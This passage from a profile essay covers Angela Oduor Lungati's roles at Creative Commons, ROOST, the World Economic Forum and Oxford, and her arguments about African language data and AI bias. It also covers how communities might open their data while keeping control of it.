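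There is little public evidence of what she did as chair. The chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, leads the staff, so what Creative Commons published about AI in those two years cannot be assumed to reflect Lungati's views. In early 2026 the organisation thanked board members for helping to convene discussions about African data, but it did not name Lungati.

Her term was due to end on 30 October 2026, and as of 3 December it was unclear whether she was still chair of Creative Commons. The organisation's *Governance* page listed her as chair on 24 October. The World Economic Forum's biography still did so on 6 November, but the Forum may not have updated it. On 22 November, Creative Commons' news page, *About CC*, had no announcement of a renewal or a successor. This is weak evidence either way, because in 2024 the organisation waited until 4 December to announce a change that had taken effect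 on 30 October. On 3 December, Creative Commons still listed her as a director, but the list no longer showed anyone's title.

### ROOST, the World Economic Forum and Oxford

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began in 2025 and develops shared safety software so that essential tools are not locked "behind proprietary walls", according to François in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. Lungati's fellow directors, listed in ROOST's *Who we are*, include Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital affairs minister. Others work for Discord and Google, which belong to the industry that Lungati has criticised for drawing talent away from nonprofits.

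Lungati was a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Data Equity by December 2024 and later moved to the one on Data Frontiers. These councils are advisory groups of outside experts. The Forum's biography of her does not give the date of the move or describe her contributions.

Lungati joined the Accelerator Fellowship Programme at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, probably in late 2025 or early 2026. The institute's announcement, *Angela Oduor Lungati joins the Accelerator Fellowship Programme*, is undated. In the institute's podcast *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), recorded in Nairobi after July 2025, the host, Caroline Green, said that Lungati "will be joining us". Lungati was already a fellow when she wrote her essay on openness, which cites a Creative Commons post based on a talk given on 31 January 2026. Her project at Oxford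 is to find out how the people who run Ushahidi deployments could share their data without harming those who supplied it.

### The honours of 2024

One of Lungati's two honours in 2024 was a Rise25 award from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. She won in the "Change Agent" category, which is for leaders and activists who push to keep AI development inclusive and accessible (Majama, 2024, *Keynote Speaker Angela Lungati*). A note on one of Lungati's articles dates the award to 2025, but Mozilla had already called her a 2024 winner in its publicity for a November 2024 conference.

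The World Economic Forum named her a Young Global Leader. Its current biography credits both honours to her leadership in "advancing inclusive and responsible AI systems". An earlier World Economic Forum profile focuses instead on her leadership of Ushahidi, which may be closer to why the Forum chose her. Neither body cites a particular AI system or result. In 2024 Ushahidi had the models from its work with Dataminr, but the Distant Voices pilots would not begin for another year, so the honours are better evidence of her standing as an advocate than of any success with AI.

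At the World Economic Forum's 2025 annual meeting in Davos, Lungati met Joy Buolamwini, another Young Global Leader, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to expose bias in AI. Lungati later hosted her in Nairobi for a screening of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about that work.

### What Lungati means by openness

In March 2024 Renata Ávila, who runs the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked Lungati about aspects of openness beyond code and licences. Lungati replied that the size and health of a project's community may be a great indicator of how open it is. If nobody outside the core team works on the code, she would ask whether people can install the software and understand how to contribute, and whether it is in a language they can use.

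A community can also be small for other reasons, and it may be that few people need the tool. A huge community can form around a product whose owner keeps the code secret. Lungati's test is most useful to people who run a project that already has an open licence and want to know what is keeping others out.

Money is one thing that keeps them out, since volunteers have to earn a living. Ushahidi took part in Outreachy, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source projects, and Lungati had hired two people from the community. But she thought nonprofits would "always be playing catch-up" with the big technology companies, which can pay far more. Some Kenyan developers told her they would join such a company for a while and then return, but she said she was still waiting for them to come back.

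She said much of the knowledge now available exists because of the open movement, and she also worried that it was "all going into proprietary models" at those companies. People may be less willing to share their work if they expect a company to build a closed product from it.

### From missing data to biased systems

Lungati's article *Here's why we need inclusive AI* appeared on the news site Context. It has no date, but it mentions the Kenyan protests of June "this year" and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which places it in late 2024. Lungati writes that Africa has about 2,000 languages, 75 of them with more than a million speakers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, concentrate on English and other languages for which they have plenty of text.

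The argument continues that a model trained on few examples of a language or a place will make more mistakes about it. African organisations often have to use such models anyway, because they lack the specialists and computing power to build their own. The mistakes affect the people missing from the data, and they matter more as institutions use AI in areas such as policing and medical diagnosis.

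Lungati saw part of this when Ushahidi looked to AI for help processing reports. She says in the Nairobi podcast that the existing systems did not cover some of the languages and missed much of the context.

Her statistics are weaker evidence. In Lungati and Green's *Data-centred technology and building AI for humanity* (2026), another Oxford podcast, she estimates that African datasets make up slightly over 10 per cent of AI training data, "maybe even less". She also points out that companies have not made clear what they train on, so outsiders cannot check her estimate. In her essay on openness, she writes that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's population but produces less than 1 per cent of its AI research, a figure that measures research output rather than training data.

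The argument depends on how well the systems work, so it does not need an exact share. Lungati notes that ChatGPT and Claude work in Swahili and asks whether they could also work in Luo, her own language. Anyone could check by asking a model the same questions in both languages and having fluent speakers mark the answers, but she does not cite such a test.

Some of her own examples also show that existing models can be useful in Kenya. One software engineer built a GPT tool on the auditor general's reports to expose corruption and examine the public debt. Other developers made tools that explained proposed laws, including the finance bill behind the 2024 protests. Ushahidi used its models to analyse millions of tweets about those protests. These projects relied on written material, much of it probably in English, so they do not show that the same tools would work for a farmer who speaks Luo.

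In the article she proposes filling the gaps in data, training more African specialists and paying for computing power. She praises Masakhane, Lelapa AI and GhanaNLP for building datasets in African languages, and Data Science Africa for its training. Distant Voices is her own practical attempt at inclusive AI.

She wants governments to help too. In Nairobi she welcomed Kenya's national AI strategy, though she said she knew the people behind it, and called on the African Union to do more to bring its members together. She argued that African countries have less influence because they work separately, while the European Union negotiates as a bloc. She also doubted that Africa should copy the energy-intensive data centres built elsewhere. Her alternative, which she calls "following the irrational path", is to use what communities already know to find approaches that need less power.

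She was due to speak on similar themes at MozFest House Zambia, a Mozilla conference in Lusaka, on 20 November 2024. Mozilla Foundation's *Explore the Schedule for MozFest House Zambia* lists her keynote as "Your Data, Your Power". Majama wrote beforehand that Lungati would explore how AI could serve social progress in Africa's diverse communities, but this preview can't confirm what she argued on the day.

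Lungati also told Green that technology is "not inherently good or bad" and that its value depends on how people use it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her case, because a model that has barely learned Luo will serve Luo speakers badly however good its user's intentions are. She partly addresses this by asking who builds a tool as well as who uses it, and she objects that too few people get to build AI.

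### Can communities open their data without losing control of it?

The most serious objection to her remedy is that more open data may mostly help the companies that already dominate AI. Creative Commons itself sets out this objection in *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*, from early 2026. In it, African researchers describe global institutions and corporations benefiting from African language datasets while the communities that made them get little recognition or return. Creative Commons concedes that its licences "cannot prevent extractive reuse once content is made open".

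This is because the licences grant permission for uses that copyright would otherwise forbid, and attach conditions to that permission. If the law already lets a company train a model on a text, the company needs no permission and can ignore the conditions. Creative Commons designed the licences this way because it did not want them to restrict anything that copyright allowed. Communities may not get to choose the terms either, since research funders often insist on a licence that requires only credit, or on giving up all rights.

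In her 2026 essay, Lungati acknowledges that collecting and sharing data can deepen exploitation, even though fairer AI needs more representative data. She calls this a paradox. In March 2024 she had described a hub where anyone could search the data from many Ushahidi deployments, and she wanted it to respect ownership, consent and local law. The Context article, written later that year, deals much more with the shortage of data than with who would control it, but by 2026 control had become her main subject.

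Ushahidi has to decide whether to open the datasets that its users have built since 2008. Lungati writes that her instinct "was, and still is, yes", but only with safeguards. She wants communities to have a governance system before anyone shares their data. She also wants licences that prevent exploitative use and a way for benefits to return to those communities. She thinks organisations should also take on responsibilities once the data has been used to train an AI system.

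In the Nairobi podcast, Lungati gave the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) as an encouraging example. She says it lets communities decide how others may use their language data and what the communities get in return. But if such a licence rests only on copyright, a company that does not need permission could ignore it too. The community would also have to control access to the files, for instance by making each user sign a contract before downloading them. Such controls would be harder to evade, but they would also create more work for small African developers, whom Lungati wants to help.

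Benefits need not be financial. Lungati told Green that people are tired of answering researchers' questions and never hearing what happened. Even where an official refuses to act, she said, Ushahidi's partners could go back to the community and explain what they had presented on its behalf. Reporting back would cost little and would not require enforcing a licence against a technology company, but it would not give people a share in a commercial product.

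It is harder to say who should make these decisions. Lungati says that whoever sets up a deployment fully owns its data, which she presents as a way of giving people agency. But that owner might be a county government or a charity, while the data records the experiences of the people who sent the reports. A county might agree to share reports that residents would rather keep private, including complaints about the county. Many of the oldest reports were anonymous, so Ushahidi could not now ask the people who sent them.

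In 2026 Lungati tested possible answers at a workshop in Oxford. She wanted the views of local communities, funders and policymakers, data stewards such as Ushahidi, AI developers and lawyers. Participants first named their main worries, and many asked who would hold power and how anyone could enforce the rules. They then compared five models, including Creative Commons licences, a data trust, community governance, and tiered access, in which outsiders see findings but not the underlying details.

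Lungati had expected most people to favour community governance, but there was "little convergence", and the group leaned towards having a trusted individual hold the data on everyone's behalf. In her account of the disagreements, a developer might object that a model blocks access to the data needed to build something useful, while a lawyer might see its point but not know how to enforce it.

A single workshop is little evidence of what communities elsewhere would choose, but it shows that Lungati has not yet found an answer that the people involved will accept, as she openly acknowledges. She now thinks they may never agree completely and that different kinds of data may need different licences. She wants a shared framework that other organisations could also use, and she planned more workshops leading up to a Data Commons Summit in October 2026. Creative Commons had not settled the matter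 either. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), published that September, it was still asking whether people who shared their work before AI became mainstream would accept how others use it now.
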